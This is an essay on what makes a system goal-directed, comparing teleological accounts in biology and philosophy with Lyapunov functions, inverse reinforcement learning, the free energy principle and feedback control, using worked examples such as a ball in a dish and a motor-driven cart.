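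If having a goal requires self-maintenance, a thermostat could have one only through the people who built or use it, because it makes none of its own parts. Yet CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, which describes a Brussels research project, lists thermostats beside hearts and macrophages (cells that chase invaders) as systems that achieve goals. The requirement may also admit flames, which partly maintain themselves because their heat melts and vaporises the wax they burn. McShea reports that Mossio and Bich, who tie purpose to self-maintenance, concede that some non-living systems of this general type might count as having purposes of a different sort.

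García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, therefore requires that the system also act for a beneficiary, which brings back Bedau's question about what can benefit. García-Valdecasas's history of the subject suggests that describing how a system produces itself doesn't answer that question. Maturana and Varela, who introduced the idea of organisms as self-producing networks in the 1970s, called them purposeless machines, but Varela later argued, together with Weber, that purpose is intrinsic to life.

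Animals also pursue ends that don't keep them alive, sometimes even sacrificing themselves. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, partly accommodate particular ends by treating goals as temporary attractors in an animal's interactions with its surroundings. These attractors are nested within the animal's self-maintenance.

### Direction from outside

In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) place the source of direction outside the system. In their field theory, a goal-directed entity sits inside a larger physical structure, a field, that influences it wherever it goes. For a bacterium, the field is the gradient of food in the water. The bacterium can sense food and swim, but nothing inside it contains information about where food is more concentrated. Because the gradient covers a wide area, the bacterium can find its way from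 many starting points and resume its course after bumping into a grain of sand.

A billiard ball struck by another has no such guidance, because the impact is local. The ball in the bowl does, and McShea accepts that it is goal-directed to a low degree. He claims only that all known goal-directed systems have this structure, and offers no definition that the ball could refute. Nagel worried about using the term so broadly, but McShea answers that a scale can still separate the ball from an embryo. However, the ball in thick oil scores at the top for persistence and plasticity, so the scale needs another criterion to place it low. McShea suggests considering the field's complexity and how precisely the entity can follow a path, but doesn't yet provide a measure that does so.

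McShea's best example is sea turtles, which return to breed where they hatched, apparently because they learn the local configuration of the earth's magnetic field when young. He argues that the field provides all the information about where the turtle is and which way home lies. But two turtles from different beaches could meet at one spot in the ocean and set off in different directions. The field there is the same for both, so the difference must come from what each turtle learned.

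Deacon and García-Valdecasas object that an autogen produces the guiding conditions within itself. Their view is closer to Babcock and McShea's than it seems, because Babcock and McShea also allow for fields inside an organism. Thyroid hormones, for instance, circulate through the body and direct the heart and liver, which lie within this larger field.

### An evolved program

The biologist Ernst Mayr placed the source of direction inside the organism. Babcock and McShea explain that he distinguished processes that simply follow natural law, such as a rock falling or hot iron cooling, from those that a built-in program controls. The program is mainly genetic, though learning can modify it, and it exists before the process starts, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. A salmon swimming to its home stream has such a program, unlike the ball. Okasha adds that Mayr thought feedback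 could make a process more precise but wasn't essential to its having a goal.

Nagel thought that Mayr's program view classified some cases wrongly. The knee reflex has an evolved program but, intuitively, no goal. And if Mayr excluded the falling rock because its motion is automatic, he would also have to exclude the workings of a clock, which he wanted to include. Nagel also thought the idea of a program that can be modified by learning was obscure. Okasha's more basic objection is that the genome isn't a fixed set of instructions. Which genes a cell uses often depends on its surroundings, so "program" is at best a metaphor.

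Okasha would keep Mayr's appeal to something internal but replace the program with a representation of the goal. The system compares its actual state with the represented goal and changes its actual state to match. This excludes the ball, which represents no goal. It also allows a system to have a goal it fails to reach, since a salmon can represent a stream that has dried up. The tadpole is a harder case, because something in its genome would presumably have to represent a frog, and biologists and philosophers dispute whether genes represent anything.

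Beni and Friston (2024) take Mayr's project in another direction by distinguishing kinds of goal-directedness according to the "temporal thickness" of a system's generative model. Temporal thickness is roughly how far through time the system's internal model of the world extends.

### The capacity to make mistakes

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, start from the fact that goal-directed activity can go wrong. Their main example is blood clotting, which prevents dangerous blood loss. Platelets, the cell fragments that help start a clot, can't detect an injury directly. They respond instead to a sequence of three amino acids that repeats along collagen, a protein that wounds expose. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker because it is distinct from the injury but reliably associated with it. A fatty plaque in an artery can present the same sequence when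 there is no injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

An animal also relies on markers to know when to stop. It stops eating partly because its stomach stretches, long before the food has nourished its tissues. If it kept eating until then, it would continue for hours and take in far too much.

The ball has no marker, because the slope pushes it directly, and it makes no mistake if it goes over the rim. But calling the clot on a plaque a mistake assumes that preventing blood loss is the goal, since the platelets respond to the sequence just as they would at a wound. Hill and colleagues assume that organisms have survival goals, so their account helps explain how goal-directed action fails but not where the goals come from.

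The idea of a marker is useful even without an answer to that question. Toads approach a rectangle that moves along its longer axis, although no worm is present. The worm *C. elegans* is at first drawn to the smell of some harmful bacteria but learns to avoid it after experience with them. Hill and colleagues cite this as evidence against field theory, because the bacteria are the same and only the worm's response has changed. The evidence supports them on the role of learning, although the worm still needs the smell to locate the bacteria.

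Hill and colleagues also describe goals that an animal reaches by an internal standard. A young male zebra finch practises his father's song thousands of times, and his dopamine neurons are more active when his version comes closer to it. This looks much more like a comparison with a wanted state than clotting does. Hill and colleagues still count both song learning and clotting as goal-directed, because they want to describe the phenomenon before deciding what mechanism explains it.

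### Goals that depend on the observer

Perhaps these accounts disagree because there is no shared property for them to describe. Okasha doubts that goal-directed things form a natural kind, a class whose members belong together whatever people think of them. The supposed class includes a tadpole's growth, a salmon's migration, the writing of an article and the running of an engine, and knowing how one works explains nothing about the others. Biologists outside psychology and neuroscience seldom use the term "goal-directed". Experiments also suggest that people are inclined from an early age to see purposes where there are none, so the members of the class may have in common only that they seem to us to aim at something.

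Hunting *Portia* spiders show how strong that impression can be. They appear to scan the terrain and plan a detour around an obstacle, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight. Experiments showed that a spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. Okasha doesn't conclude that all goals are projections. He would accept that the disputed processes form a real kind if they turned out to share an inner representation of their end states.

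Samengo goes further and argues that whether a system has a goal depends on where the observer draws its boundary. Her example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. If there are ten molecules and each can start on either side, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible starting arrangements. All of them lead to the same final arrangement, with every molecule on the left, so by Samengo's standard the gas has the goal of shrinking into the left chamber. But the demon has recorded where the molecules came from. If the boundary includes the demon and its memory, the 1,024 starting states lead to 1,024 different final states, so this larger system doesn't have that goal.

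The argument about information is sound, but it doesn't show that all goals depend on a choice of boundary. Widening the ball's boundary adds only warm oil, whereas widening the boundary in the demon's case adds the demon itself, which measures each molecule and moves a door accordingly. The demon is the part of the box most likely to have a goal, if anything there does, yet by Samengo's standard the goal disappears once the system includes it.

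Samengo argues that ascribing a goal to a system is worthwhile only when it predicts the system's behaviour with less effort than tracking every part. "The gas wants to shrink" predicts the gas's behaviour well while the demon works every day, but if the demon stops working at weekends, the prediction fails two days a week.

### What experiments could decide

Experimenters can test many claims about particular systems. They can cut off a system's energy supply and see whether its state lasts. Chemists could try to make an autogen, break its shell and see whether it closes again. Biologists can present a marker without the thing it usually signals, or look for an inner state that represents the goal and check whether changing it changes where the system ends up. This last test bears on Okasha's proposal, and it would distinguish the turtle's memory from the magnetic field. Experimenters can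 also measure how useful assuming a goal is for prediction by comparing forecasts that assume one with forecasts that don't.

Field theory makes the broader empirical claim that nothing persists in practice without a field. Inertial guidance seems to be a counterexample, because a missile can correct its course using only gyroscopes and accelerometers, without a signal from the target or any beacon. A defender could reply that gravity is the missile's field. But Babcock and McShea already count an advertising campaign as a field, and if the term covers both, it's unclear what observation could refute the theory.

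The value account is only partly testable. Bedau is right that investigation can show whether water makes a plant healthier. But no measurement will show whether a vortex has interests that water could serve, and any account that requires a beneficiary faces the same difficulty. Okasha's suggestion that people project goals onto nature is also only partly testable. Psychologists can measure the tendency to see purpose, but finding that tendency wouldn't show that every purpose people see is imaginary.

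No experiment can show that the property it detects is what makes something a goal. If an autogen repaired itself in a flask, Deacon and García-Valdecasas could say that it had a goal and a sceptic could say that it had returned to an attractor, even if they agreed on the result of every further test.

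## Can every stable system be described as minimising something?

Almost any system that settles can be described as minimising some quantity, and usually infinitely many. The ball in the dish, for example, can be said to minimise its energy, because it loses energy until it has none left. That description alone does not show that low energy is the ball's goal.

### Why energy is not quite enough

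In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove, without solving a system's equations, that the system settles. The method is to look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the system reaches its end state. Some authors also use the name for any quantity that never rises. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) gives the consequences of each definition when the quantity is zero at the end state and positive everywhere else. If the quantity never rises, the end state is stable, meaning that a system starting close enough stays close. If it falls everywhere except at the end state, the end state is asymptotically stable, meaning that nearby paths also converge on it.

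The bottom of the dish is stable for the frictionless ball but not asymptotically stable, because that ball swings for ever.

The energy of the ball in thick oil is proportional to x² + ½v², with x in centimetres and the velocity v in centimetres per second. This quantity falls at a rate of 3v², which is zero whenever the ball is at rest. The ball released 10 cm out is at rest when it starts, and the ball that overshoots the bottom is at rest for an instant after 1.2 seconds, when it turns round. Because the energy isn't falling at those moments, Lyapunov's theorem applied to the energy proves only that the ball stays near the bottom. It doesn't rule out the ball losing energy more and more slowly and stalling partway down.

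An argument usually named after the mathematician Joseph LaSalle shows that the ball must end up at the bottom. The energy can't fall below zero, so it must level off at some value. If the ball keeps coming arbitrarily close to some state forever, a ball started in exactly that state must keep its energy constant, which means its velocity must stay at zero. But the slope would set a ball at rest moving anywhere except the bottom. Rest at the bottom is therefore the only state the ball can keep approaching.

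### A quantity that falls at every moment

A different mixture of position and velocity removes the need for LaSalle's argument. Let

V = 5x² + 2xv + v² = 4x² + (x + v)².

The second form makes it clear that V is positive unless x and v are both zero. Since the ball's acceleration is −2x − 3v, V falls at a rate of 4x² + 4v², which is also positive unless both are zero. For the ball released at rest 10 cm from the bottom, the two quantities fall like this:

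| Time (seconds) | Energy, as x² + ½v² | V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 99.7 | 459.8 |
| 1 | 46.9 | 146.0 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 25.5 |

In the first tenth of a second the energy drops by 0.3 per cent and V by 8 per cent.

V differs from both the ball's distance from the bottom and its height. For the ball that overshoots, V falls from 13.0 as the ball crosses the centre to 4.05 when it turns round, even though its distance and height both increase. "The ball seeks the lowest point" is therefore a poor description of the ball's path, because part of that path goes uphill.

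### The converse theorems

Lyapunov's method uses a function to prove that a system converges, and the converse theorems show that such a function exists for systems already known to converge. José Luis Massera proved an important one in 1949. According to Teel and Praly (2000), it covers systems whose equations don't change with time and are continuously differentiable, meaning that the rates of change vary smoothly with the state. Any such system with an asymptotically stable end state has a Lyapunov function.

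Massera built the function by taking a suitable measure of the system's distance from its end state and adding it up over the whole future. For the ball, x² + v² works. If the ball starts from rest at 10 cm, the total over all future time is 125, and V is four times this total. The total shrinks as time passes because it no longer includes the moments that have passed.

In 1955 Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil each extended the result to equations that are merely continuous. Kellett gives the main condition as uniform global asymptotic stability. "Global" means that the system converges from every starting state, and "uniform" means that how well it converges doesn't depend on the starting time. The function they obtained has derivatives of every order. Massera assumed that each state has only one possible future, while Kurzweil allowed several and used the largest total among them. Kurzweil's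 version also covers a system that converges only from within a basin of attraction. Vladimir Zubov constructed another function, which is zero at the end state and approaches 1 at the edge of the basin.

These theorems require convergence as well as stability. If a system stays near its end state without approaching it, any suitable function may have to depend on time, even if the system's equations do not.

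The theorems also show that a Lyapunov function may explain little. Massera's function is a sum along the path the system will take, so it falls because the system converges. Saying that the system converges in order to reduce the function reverses the explanation. Some Lyapunov functions do come from the system's mechanism, such as the ball's energy and the function John Hopfield found for a class of recurrent neural networks, but the theorems guarantee only that some function exists.

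### Conley's theorem

Many systems have several resting points, or cycle, or behave chaotically. Charles Conley's theorem covers these too, if the motion is continuous and the space is compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges). The theorem divides the states into those the system can return to, in a loose sense, and those it cannot.

The generous sense is called chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if a path that follows the system's motion, with occasional jumps of less than a distance ε, can return to that state however small ε is. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, compare the jumps to rounding errors that an adversary arranges so that a computation seems to run in a cycle. Conley proved that there is always a continuous function that decreases along every path outside the chain recurrent set. In the version of the theorem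 stated in *A Conley-type decomposition of the strong chain recurrent set* (2017), the function is constant on each connected piece of that set. Liu (2007), in *The random case of Conley's theorem*, proves a similar result for systems subject to randomness.

A bead on an upright wire hoop illustrates both the use and the limits of Conley's theorem. Suppose the hoop sits in syrup so thick that the bead's speed depends only on its position. In still syrup, the bead slides to the bottom from every point except the exact top. Those two points are the only chain recurrent states, and the bead's height serves as Conley's function. Now suppose the syrup circulates fast enough to carry the bead round the hoop forever. Every state is then chain recurrent, and because the hoop is connected, Conley's function has the same value everywhere. The theorem still holds, but the function gives no information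 about how the bead moves.

At one intermediate speed, the current only just fails to carry the bead past the steepest part of the wire, halfway up one side. The bead comes to rest there wherever it starts, so the system is equifinal. But the slightest nudge upwards sends it over the top and almost all the way round before it settles again. No continuous function can fall throughout that journey, because the bead ends practically where it began. So a system can be equifinal without minimising anything, if its end state isn't stable. This case is rare because a small change in the current eliminates it.

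Even where Conley's function is informative, the states where it stops falling may not match the ones a theorist would call the goal. Economists often expect players who repeat a game to end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Milionis and colleagues study a variant of rock-paper-scissors and consider every continuous rule for adjusting strategies that uses no randomness and no memory of earlier play. No such rule makes the chain recurrent states match the Nash equilibria exactly. Under each rule, either the players cycle or settle on something else from some starting points, or they leave a Nash equilibrium they have already reached. Conley's theorem still gives a function that falls during play, but the states where it stops falling can't be exactly the Nash equilibria.

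### One ball, many functions

The ball has more Lyapunov functions than energy and V. It is a linear system, meaning that the rates of change of x and v are weighted sums of x and v. The weights form a matrix A, with rows (0, 1) and (−2, −3). For such a system, the Lyapunov equation links a quadratic function to the rate at which it falls:

A'P + PA = −Q

Here A' is A with its rows and columns exchanged, P contains the coefficients of the function, and Q contains those of its rate of fall. A matrix of this kind is positive-definite if the quadratic it describes is positive everywhere except at zero. In Kellett's statement of Lyapunov's result, every positive-definite Q gives a positive-definite P if the end state is asymptotically stable. One can therefore choose the rate of fall first and then solve for a function that falls at that rate.

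Choosing 4x² + 4v² gives V. Choosing 8x² + 2v² gives

W = 8x² + 4xv + v².

V and W differ by more than their units, because they can rank the same two states in opposite orders. For a ball at rest 10 cm from the bottom, V is 500 and W is 800. For a ball crossing the bottom at 25 cm per second, both are 625. The resting ball would therefore be nearer to success than the moving one if the goal were to minimise V, but further from it if the goal were to minimise W. Both functions fall along every path the ball can take, so observing those paths gives no reason to prefer either.

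A ball's path alone doesn't show that its energy is falling, let alone that the ball's purpose is to lower it. There is a good reason to prefer energy when explaining the ball in the dish, because the energy turns into heat that a thermometer can detect, but that reason depends on knowing about the dish. The motor-driven ball on the flat tray follows the same path under a push of −2x, and it has no height to lose. Its only mechanical energy is the energy of its motion, which rises when the motor starts to push.

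### Optimal for what cost?

Optimality may be more demanding. A rule is optimal for a cost if no other rule gives a lower total over time, whereas a Lyapunov function only has to fall. Work on optimal control usually starts with a cost and looks for the best feedback rule. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman did the reverse, starting with a rule and looking for all the costs that it minimises. He considered linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs.

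His question is nontrivial if the permitted costs are narrow enough that some motors are not optimal for any of them. Let f be the motor's push on the ball, and suppose that the cost at each moment is f² plus a quadratic in x and v that is never negative. No cost of this form makes the rule f = −2x optimal. The rule f = −2x − v, which also resists the ball's motion, is optimal for 4x² + 3v² + f². More generally, a rule f = −2x − kv can be optimal for a cost of this form only if k is at least about 0.61.

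The restriction disappears if the cost may include products of the state and the control. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system whose feedback depends only on the present state is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For example, the motor that Kalman's narrower class excludes minimises the total of (f + 2x)², which is zero if the motor always pushes with −2x and positive otherwise. This cost measures only departures from the motor's own rule, so the rule is optimal by construction.

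Even in the narrower class, the cost function isn't unique. The rule f = −2x − v is also optimal for 4x² + 2xv + 3v² + f². The extra term 2xv adds up to minus the square of the starting distance, whatever route the ball takes to rest at the centre. It therefore changes every rule's total by the same amount and doesn't affect which rule is best.

Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same problem when they train a program to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time. A reward can contain terms that cancel out along any route, as 2xv nearly does. Andrew Ng and colleagues called adding such terms potential shaping, and proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result and identifies every change to a reward that preserves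 the optimal policies in a given task.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell say a key difficulty is that many rewards fit the same policy. The extreme case is a constant reward. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell respond by preferring rewards under which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives. That is a sensible way to choose among rewards, but it assumes that the behaviour aims at something. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows the problem with dropping this assumption. An algorithm guaranteed to identify agents with no preferences would also have to classify agents with preferences as having none,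 because a constant reward fits their behaviour too.

More varied observations can narrow the choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents whose objective also favours some randomness in their actions. If such an agent acts on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or while discounting future rewards at two different rates, its behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. This helps someone who already knows that the agent maximises a reward, but it doesn't test whether the agent does.

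### A ball and a program that searches

Every system with an asymptotically stable end state can be described as minimising something, under the mild conditions of the converse theorems. If the choice of objective function is free enough, so can any behaviour at all, because a function that assigns 0 to what the system does and 1 to anything else will always fit. Compression-based tests of agency are meant to discount such descriptions by taking their length into account.

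Some systems really do minimise something. Consider a program that controls a motor and has a map of a dish's height at every centimetre from 40 cm left of the centre to 40 cm right of it. The program looks up the height at each of the 81 points, keeps the lowest found so far, and then drives a ball to that point. It has a cost in a much stronger sense than a ball rolling freely does, because it holds a value for places the ball has never been. If a programmer replaces height with distance from a point 5 cm right of the centre, the ball goes there instead, even though the dish hasn't changed. If there is a deep pit beyond the rim, 35 cm out, the program finds it and drives the ball over the rim, whereas a ball left to itself stays in the dish.

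The rolling ball and the program's ball both have Lyapunov functions, so having one can't distinguish them. They differ because the program evaluates its cost function and uses the result to choose. Finding this out requires inspecting the program, or intervening in ways that affect its map and its cost function separately from the dish.

Some programs are harder to classify. One might repeatedly move the ball by −0.1 times the slope of x². The slope is 2x, so the ball goes from 10 cm to 8, then 6.4, and so on. The programmer wrote the program to minimise x², but it calculates only the slope. Someone tidying the code could replace the whole step with "multiply x by 0.8". The ball would move exactly as before, but nothing in the program would correspond any longer to the function it was written to minimise.

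### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is an attempt to describe living things, and much else, as minimising a single quantity. People disagree about whether it adds anything to our understanding of agency or only redescribes a steady state.

Its basic ingredient is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a state's probability. A system in a steady state spends most of its time in probable states, so if it is pushed into an improbable one, it tends to drift back to lower surprisal. The ball does this too. The oil's molecules constantly jostle it, and in the long run the probability of each state falls exponentially as its energy rises. The ball's surprisal is therefore its energy divided by a constant that depends on the temperature, plus another constant. Saying that the ball minimises its surprisal means that it loses energy until only the jostling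 remains. This description is less arbitrary than a freely chosen Lyapunov function, because once someone has decided how to measure the state, the long-run probabilities determine a single quantity, but it adds no new property to the ball.

The free energy principle makes a stronger claim about systems that have a boundary. It divides the world into internal states, external states and a "Markov blanket" between them. Once the blanket's states are known, the external states give no further information about the internal ones. Under further assumptions, the internal states can be read as encoding beliefs about the external states. Variational free energy is surprisal plus a measure of how far those beliefs are from the correct ones, so a system that minimises it looks as if it is working out the causes of what it senses.

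Critics have attacked the derivation as well as the interpretation. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), gave counterexamples to the original version of a central step and argued that it did not justify reading the internal states as beliefs. Aguilera and colleagues, in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), found that in simple linear systems with noise, the required conditions held only in a narrow range of cases. These critiques show that a steady state alone isn't enough to justify interpreting internal states as beliefs. They don't show that the programme is beyond repair, and supporters have since revised the assumptions.

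Beni and Friston (2024) concede much of the point about agency. They write that a cup of tea cooling to room temperature minimises free energy and is end-directed in a basic sense, but can be described without attributing expectations to the cup. They treat evolution similarly. Someone who adds cold milk to the tea is different because she acts on a model of what would happen with and without the milk. In their terms, she minimises *expected* free energy, which combines the expected cost of an action with how much she expects to learn from it. Their criterion of temporal thickness therefore classes her as an agent and the tea as a system that merely settles.

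They also say that the tea is Markovian, meaning that its future depends only on its present state, and that the drinker isn't. This is a weak criterion, because it depends on what goes into the state. The ball is Markovian if its state includes velocity, but not if the state is position alone. Including the drinker's memories and plans in her present state might make her Markovian too.

The model of alternative outcomes is the stronger part of Beni and Friston's proposal, since tea has no such model. But they add that systems with such models "look as if they" evaluate the consequences of different choices. If looking that way is enough, expected free energy faces the same objection as any other cost function fitted to behaviour. Otherwise, someone has to find the model in the drinker's brain and show that changing it changes what she does with the milk.

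## How does a feedback controller differ from a system that settles?

A motor can make a ball on a flat tray move exactly as it would in a dish, so a controller must differ from a settling system in how it produces its restoring force. We can compare the two part by part using the ball in its dish and a powered cart that senses its position and drives itself back to a chosen point.

### The ball and its twin

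Suppose a constant push of d newtons acts on the ball. Its distance x from the bottom of the dish, now in metres, obeys

m x'' + c x' + k x = d

The cart has the same mass and friction but stands on a flat track, where no slope pulls it anywhere:

m x'' + c x' = u + d

Here u is the motor's force. A sensor gives the cart's position as s, a dial sets the reference value r, and the controller calculates

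u = K(r − s)

K is the controller's gain, the force it applies for each metre of error.

If the dial is set to r = 0 and the sensor is accurate, so that s = x, the motor's force is −Kx and the cart obeys m x'' + c x' + K x = d. When K equals k, this is the ball's equation. If the cart and the ball then start at the same position and velocity and receive the same push, constant or varying, their trajectories are identical. An observer couldn't distinguish them by recording their positions, or by recording their velocities or the total force on each, since these follow from the positions.

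With a mass of 1 kilogram, friction of 7 kilograms per second, k = K = 10 newtons per metre and a push of 1 newton, both systems start from rest at zero and reach 7.8 cm after one second and 9.7 cm after two. They come to rest at 10 cm, where the restoring force of 10 × 0.1 = 1 newton balances the push. Although the cart has a reference value of zero, it stays as far from zero as the ball does.

Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, describes a similar limit in psychology. Experimenters usually vary something in the surroundings and measure a response. They get an orderly relationship whether the animal only reacts or is controlling what it senses, so they can't use the relationship to tell which it is doing. Marken recommends that they instead guess which variable the system controls, disturb that variable, and see whether it moves much less than it would if nothing controlled it.

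The ball also passes that test if "should" refers to motion on a flat tray, where a push of 1 newton would carry it away at about 14 cm per second. If the calculation includes the slope, the ball fails, because it moves exactly as far as the slope allows. But the cart also moves exactly as far as its motor allows. To treat the two differently, the experimenter must already know that a controller produces the cart's restoring force and a slope produces the ball's.

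### Four ways to expose the controller

The cart has a part that only registers the cart's position. If someone disconnects it and leaves the reading stuck at zero, the motor stops pushing and the disturbance carries the cart down the track. A false reading would instead send the cart to the wrong place. The ball has no such part to disconnect, because the slope acts on it directly. The only way to stop the slope from responding to the ball's position is to remove the slope.

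The cart also has a dial. Turning it to 0.3 m moves the resting place by 0.3 m, to 0.4 m under the same push. A ball held by a spring can do nearly the same, since it will follow if someone slides the spring's far end 0.3 m along the track. The force is then k(r − x), where r is the position the spring pulls towards, so the formula for an adjustable reference value isn't unique to controllers. But someone who slides the spring quickly has to put in 0.45 joules and feels it pulling back, whereas the cart's battery supplies the energy when someone turns the dial, and that person feels nothing from the cart.

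A third test is to disconnect the battery, which stops the cart's corrections and has no equivalent for the ball. Energy measurements show the same difference without breaking anything. Slowly pushing the ball 10 cm up the slope gives it 0.05 joules of potential energy, which brings it back. When the cart returns from the same distance, the battery supplies the energy.

Finally, an engineer can raise K without touching the cart's body, whereas raising k requires a steeper dish. This is much of the practical appeal of feedback, because, as Stevens (2007), in *Control Systems*, points out, natural law or cost may prevent engineers from changing the process itself. More gain leaves less error, but it also makes the cart less tolerant of any delay between sensing and pushing:

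| Gain K (newtons per metre) | Distance off under a 1-newton push | Delay beyond which the cart's swings grow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 cm | 0.98 seconds |
| 100 | 1 cm | 0.075 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 mm | 0.007 seconds |

If the delay is too long, the motor pushes the cart according to where it used to be, and each swing is wider than the last. This never happens in a fixed dish, however steep, because the slope acts without delay and friction takes energy out of every swing.

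### Loop gain

The cart's K is in newtons per metre, so it can't be compared with the gain of a thermostat or a person. Loop gain can be compared across these systems because its units cancel. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, defines it as the change in a system's output per unit change in its input, multiplied by the change in its input per unit change in its output. William Powers founded perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to control what they sense, and Marken works within the same theory.

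The cart has a finite loop gain if it sits in a shallow dish of its own, which pushes it back with 1 newton per metre of displacement. Without the motor, a steady push of 1 newton moves the cart 1 metre. A motor with K = 30 opposes each metre of displacement with 30 newtons, and each newton moves the cart 1 metre, so the loop gain is −30. The minus sign means that the output opposes the change that caused it. With the motor on, the same push moves the cart only 1/31 of a metre, or 3.2 cm.

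Powers's subjects held a control stick and tried to keep a bar of light still on a screen while a computer disturbed it with a slowly varying random number. The typical minimum loop gain was −30, which left about 3 per cent of the disturbance uncorrected. In a mailing-list post, Powers (1992) wrote that most of the systems he and his colleagues had measured had gains well beyond −30, that some reached −200, and that visual tasks gave values in the thousands.

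Such gains are possible only if the output changes gradually. Powers shows this with a simulation that calculates the organism's output, then the resulting input, then the output again. With a loop gain of −30, the calculated values grow without limit unless the output moves only a fraction of the way to its new value at each step. The best fraction is 1/31, which reaches the steady state in one step. At 2/31, the simulation oscillates forever.

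A strong loop gain doesn't prove that a system contains a controller. In a plain dish where the restoring force rises by 31 newtons per metre, a 1-newton push also moves the ball 3.2 cm. If we assign 1 newton per metre to "the environment" and the other 30 to "the system", the loop gain is again −30. Powers stresses that his classification assumes nothing about the system's insides, which makes it useful for studying animals but means it can't exclude the dish.

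### Removing the remaining error

The cart stays 10 cm off because its motor exerts force only when there is an error. With no error, u would be zero and nothing would oppose the push. Raising K shrinks the error but can't eliminate it.

Integral action can. The controller keeps a running total of the error over time and adds a second force in proportion to that total:

u = K(r − s) + J × (total of r − s so far)

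With J = 4 newtons per metre-second, the cart moves out to about 7.8 cm under the same push and then turns back. The error is 1.4 cm after five seconds and less than half a millimetre after ten. The cart can come to rest only when the total stops changing, which happens only when the error is zero. By then the total has built up enough to supply the whole opposing newton by itself.

A standard textbook account of flies leaves out this possibility. A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns with the stripes but slightly more slowly, so they keep slipping past its eyes. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, quotes the neurobiologist Jeffrey Camhi's explanation that the fly cannot keep up perfectly because zero slip would produce zero turning. Yin objects that the slip is what the fly senses, and that the error is the difference between the slip and an internal reference value,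 probably zero. This correction is fair, but if the reference value is zero, the slip and the error are the same size, so Camhi's explanation still holds for a controller whose output is proportional to the present error. A controller that adds up past errors could keep turning with no slip at all. Powers thought that the people in his visual tasks had such integrating outputs, with a steady gain too high to measure accurately.

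The effect of integral action is also visible in a record of positions. The cart ends where it began while the push continues, so the push has done no net work on it, yet friction has turned some energy into heat. That energy must have come from a store or a supply. A ball starting at rest at the lowest point of its dish has no energy to give up, so it can't move away under a constant push and then come all the way back. If the observer knows that the push stayed constant, the cart's return rules out a simple ball in a dish. It doesn't prove that anything compared the position with zero, because a timer that tilted the tray at the right moment could produce the same movement.

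### Does control require energy?

Powers and Marken deny that a system controls something merely because it returns to equilibrium. Powers (1994), in *Perceptual Control Theory at 40*, defines control as acting on a variable to keep it in an arbitrary state despite unpredictable influences of comparable size. In his example, a heavy child and a light child sit on opposite ends of a seesaw, with the heavy child's end on the ground. A helper presses down on the light child's end, pressing less hard as it sinks, until the board is level.

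The helper gets the force from food eaten earlier, whereas information about the board's angle arrives as reflected light, which exerts no measurable force on the board. Nerves and muscles amplify that faint signal enormously. Powers contrasts this with a mechanical substitute, a cable that drags a weight towards the light child whenever the heavy end sinks. He says all such devices fail because no more energy can come out of a physical system than went in.

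This is right about lifting the heavy child. If the children's weights differ by 100 newtons and each seat has to move 40 cm, levelling the board takes 40 joules, which a seesaw without a store or supply of energy can't provide. But springs can hold an already level board steady against a large disturbance without using fuel. If a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre is fastened under each end, the heavy side sinks by only 5 millimetres when the children climb on. The need for energy therefore can't be why stiff springs don't control the board's angle.

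The springs do fail the part of Powers's definition that requires an arbitrary state. The helper could decide to hold the board at a slant, but the springs won't do that until someone moves a spring's fixed end or replaces the spring. Energy matters again here because shifting the board to a new angle against the children's weight takes work.

A power supply is also not enough to make a system a feedback controller. A table-tennis ball hovers in the upward jet from a hairdryer and slides back after a gentle nudge. It falls when the power goes off, yet nothing in the hairdryer senses the ball. The steady tank in *General System Theory* is a similar case, sustained by a flow of material. An arm may work similarly. *Mass-Spring System and the Pollit-Bizzi Experiment* describes a model in which the brain's command sets the stiffness of opposing muscles and the arm settles at the angle where they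 balance. The command stays the same even if an experimenter has secretly moved the arm beforehand. The muscles burn fuel, but nothing in the model compares the arm's position with a desired one.

Powers's stronger point is that control depends on one-way connections. When one object pushes another through a spring, the second pushes back equally hard through the same spring. The seesaw barely affects the helper watching it, but the helper's push can move two children. This requirement excludes springs and the hovering ball, because in both the restoring force acts directly between the object and whatever pushes it back. It includes the cart if the sensor exerts no noticeable force on the cart.

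Powers also grants that once the helper counts as part of the system, the forces balance and everything is in equilibrium again. But the helper's brain now determines where the equilibrium lies, and the helper can move it.

Marken gives overlapping reasons in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. Marken argues that heading for a goal isn't enough to show purpose. A control system also varies its actions to oppose whatever would keep it from the goal, sometimes by taking another route. Requiring a system to oppose disturbances doesn't exclude the ball, for the same reason that requiring persistence didn't. Marken's model does exclude the ball, but only through its structural requirement that the system contain a perceptual signal, a reference signal and a comparator. That requirement alone separates the cart from the ball.

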